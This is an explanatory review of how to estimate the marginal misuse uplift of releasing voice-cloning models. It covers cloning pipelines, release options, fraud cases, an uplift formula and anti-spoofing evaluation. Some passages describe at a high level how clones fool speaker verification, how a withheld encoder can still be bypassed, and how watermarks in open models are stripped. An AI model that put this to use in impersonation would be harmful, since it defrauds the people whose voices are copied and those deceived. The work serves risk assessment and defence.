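# Measuring the marginal misuse uplift of releasing generative voice models

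## Voice cloning, and the ways a voice model can be released

Voice cloning means generating new speech that sounds like a particular real person. A current system needs something for the voice to say and a recording of that person, called the reference clip, which is often a few seconds long. Engineers have worked on artificial speech for more than fifty years, but for most of that time, copying a voice required a large set of recordings and a new database for each person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces how the amount of data needed shrank until, in the early 2020s, researchers had models that could imitate speakers absent from the training data.

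Voice cloning has legitimate uses. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists video dubbing, audiobooks and accessibility tools, and *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds assistive devices for people with speech impairments, who may have lost their original voice. Voice cloning has also been misused. Sun and colleagues describe a 2019 fraud in which a cloned chief executive's voice led a British energy company to transfer $243,000, and robocalls to voters during the 2024 US primaries that imitated President Joe Biden.

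Anyone who trains a good voice cloning model has to decide who can use it, and in particular whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. That decision should depend on marginal uplift, which is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it does not, with attackers free to use other tools either way. The total harm from voice cloning is a poor guide to marginal uplift. Harm can be large while one more release adds almost nothing, because attackers already have tools just as good, and a single release might add a lot in a place or language where harm is small only because no good tool exists there yet. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, found that open Turkish systems differ by an order of magnitude in how intelligible they are, so the claim that attackers already have equivalent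 tools needs checking for each language.

### From a reference clip to a new sentence

Confucius4-TTS, which Wang and colleagues built at the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, is a fair example of how current models work. Its first component is a speaker encoder, a network that turns the reference clip into a speaker embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises how the person sounds. During training, the researchers used one recording of a speaker as the reference and a different recording of the same speaker as the target to reproduce. Because the words in the two recordings differ, the embedding helps only with what the recordings share, which is mostly the voice.

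The words come next. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, reads the text and predicts a sequence of semantic tokens, which are codes for short stretches of speech. If *x* is the text, *e* the speaker embedding and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the tokens, the model assigns the whole sequence the probability

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x,e)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x,\,e,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

and training pushes this number up for the tokens of the real recording. Each new token depends on the text, on the voice, and on everything the model has generated so far.

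Another network then uses flow matching to convert the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has in each frequency band at each moment. In training, the researchers blend a real spectrogram with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the real spectrogram. In use, it starts from pure noise and follows that direction in small steps. The network also uses the reference clip again at this stage, as a second embedding and as a sample spectrogram to match. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

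*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes much the same chain in CosyVoice 3.0, a widely used system, while *BareWave* (2026) presents a model that turns text directly into a sound wave, with no separate vocoder. Instead of using a single embedding, some systems take the clip with its transcript and continue the recording with new words. Others keep the clip as a sequence of tokens, without a transcript.

### Speech as the input, and training on one speaker

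Unlike the methods above, which start from text, voice conversion starts from another person's speech, keeps the words, and replaces the voice. *X-VC* (2026) presents a streaming version that outputs the converted voice while the source speaker is still talking.

Researchers disagree on whether conversion counts as cloning. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, reserve the word for text-to-speech, whereas Fan and colleagues include both. The wider usage makes more sense for a question about misuse, since a person on the phone hears only the result. Still, the two methods suit different abuses. Text-to-speech can read one script to thousands of people without a human speaker. Conversion needs a human speaker for every call, but that person can listen, hesitate and reply. This difference is shrinking, because a language model can write replies for a fast text-to-speech system. Saygili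 and colleagues built Alania-2 partly for telephone assistants, and its engine produces the first audio 32 milliseconds after a single request.

Cloning methods differ in how much training each new voice needs. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on recordings of one person. Zero-shot cloning involves no training on the target, and the model instead copies the voice from a reference clip when it generates speech. Azzuni and El Saddik use "few-shot" for fine-tuning on very little speech, from a few seconds to five minutes. Sun and colleagues describe early neural fine-tuning as requiring considerable computation and a separate copy of the model for every speaker. Zero-shot cloning removed both requirements, and with them most of the effort an impersonator once had to spend on each new victim.

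Fine-tuning still copies a voice more closely than zero-shot cloning. Saygili and colleagues compared the two methods on four speakers, using a score, with a maximum of 1, for how similar a clone's speaker embedding is to that of a genuine recording. Zero-shot clones averaged about 0.66 and fine-tuned clones 0.77. The sample is small, but the gap is more than twice the 0.05 below which the researchers advise against reading much into a difference. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can usually fine-tune them, so a developer who tests only zero-shot cloning before releasing the weights will underestimate how closely the model can copy a voice.

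### Forms of release

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Five points on that gradient cover most voice model releases.

| Form | What outsiders get | What the developer can still see | What the developer can still revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description of the method | No outside use exists to see | Nothing; the ideas stay public |
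| Preset voices | Speech in a fixed set of voices | All use if the developer hosts the model, none if users download it | Access if hosted, nothing if downloaded |
| Hosted cloning with checks | Clones of voices that users upload | Accounts, uploaded clips and generated speech | Accounts, single voices or the whole service |
| Gated download | The weights, in exchange for contact details and agreement to terms | Who asked for the weights | Future downloads |
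| Open weights | The weights | At most a count of downloads | Nothing that anyone has already copied |

A paper published without its model can still discuss misuse. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) names impersonation and attempts to fool speaker verification among its model's risks. It also lists what "any release should" document, which suggests that the model had not yet been released.

OpenAI moved its Voice Engine model, which imitates a speaker from a 15-second sample, through several of these stages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it built the model in late 2022 and tested it internally, offered preset voices made with professional actors during 2023, and let a small group of trusted partners create custom voices in March 2024. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the voice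 was artificial. Today OpenAI lets eligible customers create a voice from a recording, but requires a separate recording in which the speaker consents.

Developers can also release preset voices for people to run on their own computers. The French laboratory Kyutai (2025) published a speech model's weights with hundreds of ready-made voices, but withheld the encoder, which turns a new reference clip into an embedding, "to prevent abuse". The aim is to let the public generate speech but not clone new voices, though this may not work. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) examined a different model with the same kind of partial release and concluded that withholding the encoder "removed a convenience but not the capability".

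The protection that hosting a voice-cloning model offers depends on the host's checks. On Alania-2, whose weights are not public, every user who clones a voice must declare that the speaker consents. For a fine-tuned clone, the speaker must also read a random sentence aloud, live, in a voice that matches the uploaded recordings. When Saygili and colleagues tested the voice match on 13 consenting speakers, it wrongly accepted 0.45% of pairings between different people. Zero-shot clones skip the live reading, and the researchers admit that the user's declaration is then the only safeguard against misuse. Because the model is hosted, they can fix this later for every user at once, and they plan to.

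Gating a model restricts it less than the term suggests. Under the *Gated models* rules of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, users must share their username and email address, plus whatever else the model's author asks for. The terms of *pocket-tts*, a later Kyutai model that does include cloning, forbid imitating anyone without explicit and lawful consent. The developer learns who agreed to these terms but not what they do with the model. Anyone with access can also post an ungated copy, lawfully if the licence permits copying, and someone has already done so with at least one gated cloning model.

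When a model's weights are open, whoever runs it controls the safeguards. *TontaubeV1* (2026) accompanies its downloadable weights with advice to obtain permission for reference voices, authenticate callers, log access and maintain procedures for handling abuse. This is sensible advice for a company offering a service, but it does not constrain a fraudster who runs the model alone. Watermarks, which are inaudible marks that let software recognise generated speech, also depend on the user's cooperation. *BanglaBox* (2026), a project that adapted an existing cloning model to Bangla, kept the original model's watermark. Kyutai left watermarking out of its open model, partly because it considered watermarks easy for users of such models to switch off. An open model's watermark therefore probably identifies mostly speech from people who had no reason to remove it.

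Solaiman and colleagues also separate release from access, meaning whether people can actually use what a developer has made available. They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model, takes at least $200,000 of graphics processors, so most people cannot run it, whatever the licence allows. Voice models have no such barrier. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page describes a cloning model from January 2026 with 100 million parameters, small enough to run in real time on an ordinary computer processor. Ease of use also affects access, and a closed model with a friendly interface can reach abusers who lack the technical skill to run a model from its weights.

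Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully replace. The Bangla project depended on having a model to adapt. Saygili and colleagues generated nine-tenths of Alania-2's training speech with VoxCPM2, an open model from another team. Solaiman and colleagues point out that running a model locally keeps sensitive data private and guarantees access to the same version indefinitely. For people who speak through a clone of their lost voice, this means no company can discontinue the clone. Withholding the weights gives up these benefits, though most dubbing and narration could continue through a hosted service.

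### Three targets of misuse

A cloned voice may have to get past an automated identity check, a person on the phone, or a public audience. Success with one is weak evidence of success with the others, so each needs to be measured separately.

Automated checks rely on speaker verification, software that decides whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Some banks use it to let customers into their accounts, and in 2024 OpenAI listed phasing out that practice among the aims of its Voice Engine preview. Measurement is fairly clean because a researcher can submit many clones to a system and count how many it accepts.

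A person on the phone judges a cloned voice differently from a speaker-verification system. Fan and colleagues define the attacker's goal as getting either human listeners or a verification system to take the clone for the target. The scores that developers publish mainly concern verification systems, because the usual similarity score comes from a speaker-verification network. Sun and colleagues warn that automatic measures often miss rhythm, emotion and emphasis. A listener's judgment also depends on the situation. In a distress scam, a supposed relative in trouble asks urgently for money, and the person who answers has little time to think and no second recording to compare. A verification system might therefore reject a clone that is good enough for that call, or accept one that would sound wrong to the target's mother.

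The effects of voice cloning are hardest to measure when the audience is the public. In Baltimore, police arrested a school's athletic director who had allegedly used voice cloning to attribute racist and antisemitic remarks to the principal. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 569 incidents drawn from public databases and US government fraud reports. Members of the general public were the victims in 235 incidents and high-profile individuals in 150. The researchers caution that their collection does not show how common or how severe each kind of harm is. For a false recording, it would be difficult even to decide what to count, because the recording harms the person it imitates whether or not any one listener believes it, and no transaction shows when the deception worked.

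## What marginal uplift means and how it is calculated

Estimating marginal uplift requires comparing the harm with a release to the harm without it. Early arguments about voice cloning mostly described the harm with the release. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed that AI researchers assess the risks of a new capability before publishing it. Its example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full was speech synthesis in a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for disinformation and automated phishing aimed at individuals. The report also argued for openness on the grounds that security researchers can use such tools to test defences. As a compromise, it suggested "central access licensing", essentially offering the capability as a hosted service.

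In the same passage, Brundage and colleagues noted that a company called Lyrebird would reportedly soon offer voice cloning as a service. They drew no conclusion from this, but such a service would reduce the marginal uplift from publishing a model, because some criminals could get clones from Lyrebird instead. The better Lyrebird checked its users, the smaller the reduction would be.

### From a capability to lasting harm

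*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) divides what has to happen between a research result and lasting harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use, with voice cloning as the running example.

Awareness means people with bad intentions know about a capability and believe it would help them. Groups that already manipulate politics with edited voice clips, for example, are more likely to notice a demonstration of voice cloning. Belief can be a separate obstacle, since a scammer who sees the potential may still have to convince a superior that the technology is worth the cost.

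Deployment depends on how hard the capability is to use. Ovadya and Whittlestone asked whether criminals would need a machine learning expert, a programmer or no specialist, and whether they could rebuild a cloning system from the published papers, models and code. If a commercial product demands consent or adds watermarks, it also matters how hard those limits are to bypass. Phone scammers might be able to add a cloned voice to routines that already work, without changing their strategy. In the United States in 2019, callers could also easily fake a phone number so that a call seemed to come from a relative.

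Criminals may stop using voice cloning if it earns them too little, if it gets them caught, or if they can't tell whether it helps.

Ovadya and Whittlestone coined the term "access ratchet" for movement along this path, because wider access to a technology is rarely reversible. A capability is much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and criminals know it is profitable. They were therefore not much reassured when nobody had misused a capability yet, since it could still be at any point on the path. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. They thought this made harmful use vastly less likely, but one release could end that protection.

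Voice cloning is much further along the path now. Criminals were already using synthetic voices for fraud when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, and cloning models now run on ordinary computer processors. One more English model probably adds little to awareness, but it could still make deployment easier. A model in a language with poor open tools could make it much easier.

### The six-step framework

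*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) put the comparison between the two amounts of harm at the centre of the debate. It defines marginal risk as the extra risk to society from misuse of open foundation models, compared with closed models or older technology. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many uses, and the paper counts one as open if its weights are widely available. Marginal risk is nearly the same idea as marginal uplift, except that marginal risk leaves the choice of comparison to the analyst.

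The framework has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first identifies the threat by naming the misuse, the people who would attempt it, their resources and their method. The analyst then establishes the existing risk, which is how much of this harm happens without open models. The third step is to identify existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as criminal penalties.

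The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. An open model may duplicate what attackers already have, or produce output that existing defences already catch. It may also make a new kind of attack possible, or produce more attacks than the defences can handle. For a distress scam, the analyst must first know how often callers already pass for relatives, with existing tools or without a clone, and then ask what a new model adds.

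The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend against the new risk, since banks, police and software companies will react to it. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running a model will fall.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low for the models of early 2024, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Fine-tuned open models let people without expertise make images of a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Voice cloning resembles the second case, since users can fine-tune a model on one person and run it on cheap hardware. It is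 probably harder to defend against in one respect, because a scam call puts nothing online that a platform could take down.

They also graded seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse. For voice cloning they chose Ovadya and Whittlestone.

| Step | Grade | What the study covered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Clear | Financial scams with cloned voices, by people with or without machine learning expertise | Nothing |
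| Existing risk | Partial | Some mention of financial crimes | The wider effect of voice-cloning scams on society |
| Existing defences | Partial | Safeguards at two companies, Synthesia and Lyrebird | Whether the safeguards worked |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Partial | How openness makes a system easier to reproduce and modify, and the access ratchet | More than a minimal comparison with closed models or other technology |
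| Ease of defence | Partial | Release options, such as when to publish and which parts | How much of the added risk these options would remove |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Clear | Assumptions about open and closed models and how developers release them | Nothing |

A study can describe a defence without showing how much it helps, as in the third row. Ovadya and Whittlestone explained that Lyrebird made users speak particular phrases, which makes it harder to clone someone's voice from a recording found elsewhere, but they did not report how many impersonators this stopped.

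The grades are a little unfair to Ovadya and Whittlestone, whose paper was about release practices and declined to argue for any specific one. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that an incomplete study may still be sound, but argued that it cannot show by itself that open models add to the risk. Only one of the seven studies, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, addressed every step clearly. Its researchers measured the existing risk, finding that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also traced most of the computer-generated material to one family of open image models. Ovadya and Whittlestone had no comparable figures for voice cloning.

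The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones.

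### A formula for one route of misuse

The six steps cover what an analyst needs to find out, but not how to combine the findings into a number. Risk analysts in other fields usually multiply the frequency of attempts by the probability of success and the harm each success causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. The same approach gives a simple formula for one route of misuse, such as distress scams in one country.

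Let *N* be the number of attempts a year and *L* the average loss when an attempt succeeds. Let *s*₀ be the success rate with the best existing tool and *s*₁ the rate with the new model. Without the release, the expected yearly harm is *L* × *N* × *s*₀. With the release, a share *a* of the existing attempts switches to the new model, the rest carry on as before, and attackers make *dN* new attempts that would not otherwise have happened. The expected harm becomes

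$$L\times\left[\,N\times(1-a)\times s_0+N\times a\times s_1+dN\times s_1\,\right]$$

Subtracting the harm without the release leaves

$$\text{Uplift}=L\times\left[\,N\times a\times(s_1-s_0)+dN\times s_1\,\right]$$

The term with *N* is the quality effect, which comes from existing attempts succeeding more often. The term with *dN* is the volume effect, which comes from the additional attempts. Brundage and colleagues predicted both effects in 2018, expecting AI to make attacks more effective and to let more people attack, more often and against more targets.

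As an invented example, suppose scammers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed with the best existing tool, and each success costs the victim $1,000. The yearly harm without the release is then $20,000. The table gives the uplift from four different models.

| New model | *s*₁ | *a* | *dN* | Quality effect | Volume effect | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, and attracts new scammers | 3% | 50% | 200 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 |
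| No better than existing tools, but attracts new scammers | 2% | 50% | 200 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Much better, but few scammers adopt it | 10% | 1% | 0 | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| Worse, but much cheaper to use | 1% | 50% | 1,000 | −$5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The second row is relevant to a common argument for releasing a model, that attackers already have equally good tools. If so, the quality effect is zero regardless of the number of attempts. The volume effect can remain, because a model that is equally good but easier to run may draw in people who were not attempting the fraud before. To show that the uplift is near zero, a developer needs evidence about both new attempts and quality.

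The quality effect also has a ceiling, unlike the volume effect. If existing tools already get past an identity check 90% of the time, a perfect clone can raise the success rate of existing attempts by at most ten percentage points.

The formula assumes attackers already use the best existing tool. If many use a worse tool or no voice clone, a new model that is easy to use could raise their success even if it is no better than the best tool, and the formula would not count that gain. The formula also treats every new attempt as extra crime. If half of the 200 new calls came from people who gave up text-message fraud to make them, the harm from those abandoned messages should be subtracted from the total.

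The average loss may also change, since a more convincing voice could help scammers target richer victims. If the 500 attempts that switch still succeed 2% of the time, but the loss per success rises from $1,000 to $1,500, the ten successes cause an extra $5,000 of harm. That equals the whole quality effect in the table's first row. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility separately for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calling it "target uplift", and got mixed results.

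Murray and Quarks's team also measured uplift as a ratio, whereas the formula here uses a difference. Their "volume uplift" is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, and their "efficacy uplift" is the same ratio for the probability of success. In the table's first row, attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,200, a ratio of 1.2, and the average success rate rises from 2% to about 2.6%, a ratio of 1.29. Their product, 1.55, matches the rise in harm from $20,000 to $31,000. Ratios make it easy to compare different kinds of attack, but they don't show the scale of the harm. The same ratio of 1.55 means an uplift of $11,000 in this example and $11 million for a fraud a thousand times larger.

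### Evidence for each symbol

Each symbol needs a different kind of evidence, and some are much easier to estimate than others.

| Symbol | Evidence that could inform it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, existing attempts | Fraud reports, bank and telephone records, public surveys | Many victims never report, and failed attempts leave few traces |
| *L*, average loss | Reported losses, bank records of refunds | A few very large cases can dominate the average |
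| *s*₀, success with the best existing tool | Tests of existing tools on the same task and the same targets as the new model | Laboratory conditions differ from real calls |
| *s*₁, success with the new model | Tests before release, including tests after fine-tuning | Attackers may improve the model after release |
| *a*, share that switches | Uptake of earlier models, cost, ease of use, abuse reports from hosted services | Download counts do not reveal anyone's purpose |
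| *dN*, new attempts | Changes in fraud after earlier releases, estimates by fraud investigators | Many other causes of fraud change at the same time |

Experiments can inform the two success rates most directly, but laboratory results must first be converted into success rates for whole scam attempts. A scam call succeeds only if the caller reaches a suitable person, that person accepts the voice, and the money arrives. For such chains, Murray and Quarks's team multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose everything apart from the voice goes right in 5% of calls, and listeners accept 60% of clones from the best existing tool and 80% from a new model. The 20-point gain in the laboratory then raises the success rate of the whole attempt by one point, from 3% to 4%, which means a third more victims for the same number of calls.

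This calculation assumes that the other steps stay the same. A more convincing voice might also make a victim quicker to send money, so laboratory tests of the voice alone could underestimate the effect.

Where no measurements exist, analysts can ask experts for estimates. Murray and Quarks's team asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each factor in one ransomware scenario, in which attackers lock a small company's data and demand payment. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. One possible reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. Of the three quantities in the uplift formula (*N*, *L* and *dN*), *dN* is the hardest to estimate because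 it counts attempts that nobody has made yet. It also accounts for the entire uplift in the second row of the table above.

Phishing by amateurs was the closest of the team's nine scenarios to voice fraud, and it showed the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025. That finding deserves little weight here because the estimates for this scenario came from a language model prompted to act as several different experts, and it worked from benchmarks of hacking skill that do not test the ability to deceive people. The researchers also advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

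Murray and Barrett's team recommend giving every input as a most likely value with a range, then simulating many combinations to see how uncertain the total is. For voice cloning, the total would probably have a wide range, but the simulation would still show which input adds most to the uncertainty, and therefore what to measure next.

### The choice of baseline

The formula compares releasing the model with keeping it unavailable while attackers keep their existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues call this baseline the status quo, and they also allow other baselines, such as release through a hosted service. The release could also be compared with a world without any voice cloning.

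The choice of baseline can change the uplift several-fold. Open release of the first model in the earlier table leads to $31,000 of harm a year. Suppose that if the developer hosted the model instead, scammers would get past its checks and use it in 200 of their existing attempts, and would also make 100 new attempts. The harm would then be $25,000. Suppose also that without any voice cloning, scammers would make 800 attempts as ordinary impostors and succeed 1% of the time, for a harm of $8,000.

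| Baseline | Harm under the baseline | Added harm from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted release of the same model | $25,000 | $6,000 |
| Status quo, with existing tools only | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| No voice cloning at all | $8,000 | $23,000 |

The largest figure includes harm that older tools already cause, so it does not measure marginal uplift, though it might help a government decide how much to spend on defences against voice cloning. The choice between the remaining baselines depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If the alternative is to shelve the model, the status quo is the right comparison. If the alternative is to sell access, the developer should compare open weights with hosting and also count the $5,000 that hosting adds to the status quo.

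The result for the hosted baseline depends almost entirely on the service's checks. If the checks stopped every scammer, hosting would add no harm, so opening the weights would add the full $11,000. If they stopped nobody, and scammers used the service as freely as they would use downloaded weights, opening the weights would add nothing. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer. Alania-2, for example, relies on users' declarations for zero-shot clones.

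According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI compared its open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b with both its own leading closed model and rival open models before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the closed model, and the rival open models performed about as well. This is good evidence that the new model gave attackers little extra capability of the kind tested. The test is equivalent to comparing *s*₁ with *s*₀, and does not measure how many people would use the model or what they would do with it.

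Any baseline also goes out of date. If another developer would have published an equally good voice model six months later, the first release adds only six months of harm, about $5,500 in the example. Once a model is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so many small uplifts can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow, because users can keep fine-tuning the model. They recommend that developers test again after any important change to a model's training, abilities or release method.

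Defences can raise or lower the uplift. If banks and phone companies halved every success rate in the example, the $11,000 uplift would also halve. But if a new detector caught only the existing tools, cutting *s*₀ to 1% while *s*₁ stayed at 3%, the uplift would rise to $16,000, because a scammer would gain more by switching to the new model.

### What the calculation leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk and does not count the downsides of keeping a model closed. The formula also omits these considerations, so a developer cannot decide whether to publish from an uplift of $11,000 a year alone. That figure leaves out every benefit of open weights, such as a lasting clone for someone who has lost their voice.

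The framework can also identify defences that require several organisations to act together, but it cannot make them do so. For example, a developer of voice-cloning models might assume that banks will stop accepting voices as proof of identity. If the banks instead wait for developers to withhold their models, attacks will succeed more often than estimated.

The framework covers only known kinds of misuse. An analyst can apply the formula separately to distress scams, attacks on identity checks and other frauds, then add up the results, as long as each kind of fraud has attempts to count and losses to average. Risks that nobody has yet understood, which Kapoor and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", would count as zero in this sum.

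## Tests of cloned voices against speaker verification

The two success rates in the uplift formula are easiest to measure when the target is a speaker verification system. Banks and apps have used these systems to approve logins and payments, so a cloned voice that passes one could enable theft.

### How a verifier accepts or rejects a voice

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in a speaker verification system, or verifier: training, enrolment and recognition. In training, developers show a network recordings of many people until it produces similar speaker embeddings for two recordings of the same person and different embeddings for different people. In enrolment, a customer speaks for a while and the system stores the resulting embedding. In recognition, someone who claims to be that customer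 speaks, and the system compares an embedding of that speech with the stored one.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity. If *e* is the stored embedding and *v* the new one,

$$\text{score}(e,v)=\frac{e\cdot v}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The system accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. The comparison does not check whether a live person is speaking, so the first documented attacks, in the 1990s, needed only a recording of the customer.

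Whoever runs the verifier chooses the threshold. Raising it lowers the false acceptance rate, the share of ordinary impostors (other people speaking in their own voices) that the system accepts. It also raises the false rejection rate, the share of genuine customers that the system rejects. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. A verifier with an EER of 5% can be set to accept 5% of ordinary impostors and reject 5% of genuine customers, though a bank would probably choose a stricter threshold and reject more genuine customers.

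Unlike the two error rates, the spoof acceptance rate involves clones. It is the share of synthetic impersonations that the system accepts as the real person, and some researchers call it the bypass rate or attack success rate. The uplift formula uses it for the voice step of *s*₀ and *s*₁.

Some researchers instead add clones to the trials and recompute the EER. Jung, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *SASV 2022*, found that a conventional verifier had an EER of 23.83% on a mixture of genuine speakers, ordinary impostors and clones. The best of 23 teams in their competition reduced this to 0.13% by adding protection against synthetic speech. The EER is calculated at the threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are equal, whereas a bank's threshold is fixed, so 23.83% is not the share of clones that would pass a bank's voice check.

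### Measures for a verifier with a countermeasure

A bank can place a countermeasure, a detector of synthetic or replayed speech, beside its verifier. The countermeasure stops some clones and also turns away some genuine customers, so the bank has to weigh one error against another. The organisers of ASVspoof, a series of research competitions on detecting fake speech, do this with cost measures. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, define the architecture-agnostic detection cost function, or a-DCF, as

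$$\text{a-DCF}=\alpha\,P_{\text{miss}}+(1-\gamma)\,P_{\text{non}}+\gamma\,P_{\text{spf}}$$

Here *P*miss is the share of genuine customers that the whole system rejects, *P*non the share of ordinary impostors it accepts, and *P*spf the share of clones it accepts. The weights come from assumptions about how common each kind of caller is and how much each error costs. The organisers assumed that 94.05% of callers are genuine, 0.95% are ordinary impostors and 5% are clones, and that a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection. This gives

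$$\alpha=\frac{0.9405}{10\times(0.0095+0.05)}\approx1.58\qquad\gamma=\frac{0.05}{0.0095+0.05}\approx0.84$$

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that accepts everybody scores 1.

The older tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, applies when the verifier and the countermeasure are separate components. Suppose the verifier alone rejects a share *m* of genuine customers and accepts a share *f* of ordinary impostors and a share *g* of clones. The countermeasure rejects a share *r* of live callers and passes a share *q* of clones. If the two components err independently, the average cost per call is

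$$C_0+C_1\,r+C_2\,q$$

with

$$C_0=C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,m+C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,f,\qquad C_1=C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}-C_0,\qquad C_2=C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi_{\text{spf}}\,g$$

*C*miss and *C*fa are the costs of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance, and each π is the share of calls from one kind of caller. *C*₀ is the cost of the verifier's mistakes with live callers. *C*₁ is the cost of a countermeasure that rejects every live caller, less *C*₀, because rejecting them all also prevents the verifier's mistakes. *C*₂ is the cost of the clones that fool the verifier.

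In an invented example, a verifier rejects 5% of genuine customers and accepts 5% of ordinary impostors and 80% of clones. A countermeasure then stops 90% of clones but wrongly rejects 4% of live callers.

| | Verifier alone | Verifier with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine customers rejected | 5% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary impostors accepted | 5% | 4.8% |
| Clones accepted | 80% | 8% |
| Average cost per call | 0.452 | 0.127 |
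| a-DCF | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| t-DCF | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The a-DCF divides the cost per call by 0.595, the cost of accepting every caller, while the t-DCF divides the same cost per call by 0.452, the cost of the verifier without any useful countermeasure. The organisers also report a tandem EER, the error rate at the pair of thresholds where all three kinds of error are equally common.

Measures such as the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) help a bank choose between defences, but they are less useful to a developer estimating uplift, who needs only the share of clones accepted. A system can lower its a-DCF by wrongly rejecting fewer customers, which makes no difference to a thief, and the a-DCF's weights assume that one call in twenty is a clone.

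### The ASVspoof competitions

The first ASVspoof competition was in 2015. The 2019 edition was the first to include attacks from neural networks, such as the speech generators WaveNet and Tacotron. It had separate tracks for synthetic speech sent straight into a system and for recordings played to a microphone. The 2021 edition kept both tracks and added one for deepfakes posted online. It also put speech through phone lines and compression, and took some of its fakes from a 2020 voice conversion competition. Before the 2021 edition, all the genuine speech had come from about 100 people recorded in studio conditions.

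Detectors eventually reached low error rates on these datasets. In *From One Stolen Utterance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report best EERs of 1.13% on the 2019 data, from a detector called AASIST, and 2.85% on the 2021 deepfake track.

For ASVspoof 5, the organisers made the test harder. The genuine speech came from almost 2,000 people recording audiobooks at home with their own equipment. Volunteers at universities and research institutes made the attacks in two rounds. One group built text-to-speech systems, and the organisers trained stand-in verifiers and countermeasures on the output. Another group then built new systems, tested their clones against the stand-ins, and tuned the generators before producing the final attacks. In earlier editions, the organisers had checked only that the attacks fooled a verifier.

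The ASVspoof 5 challenge included 32 attacks, ranging from old methods that join fragments of recorded speech to neural models such as Tacotron 2, VITS and the zero-shot cloner XTTS. Sixteen appeared only in the final evaluation, and seven of those used extra processing designed to fool the spoofing detector, the speaker verifier or both. The organisers' own verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% on ordinary impostors and a much higher rate on the attacks.

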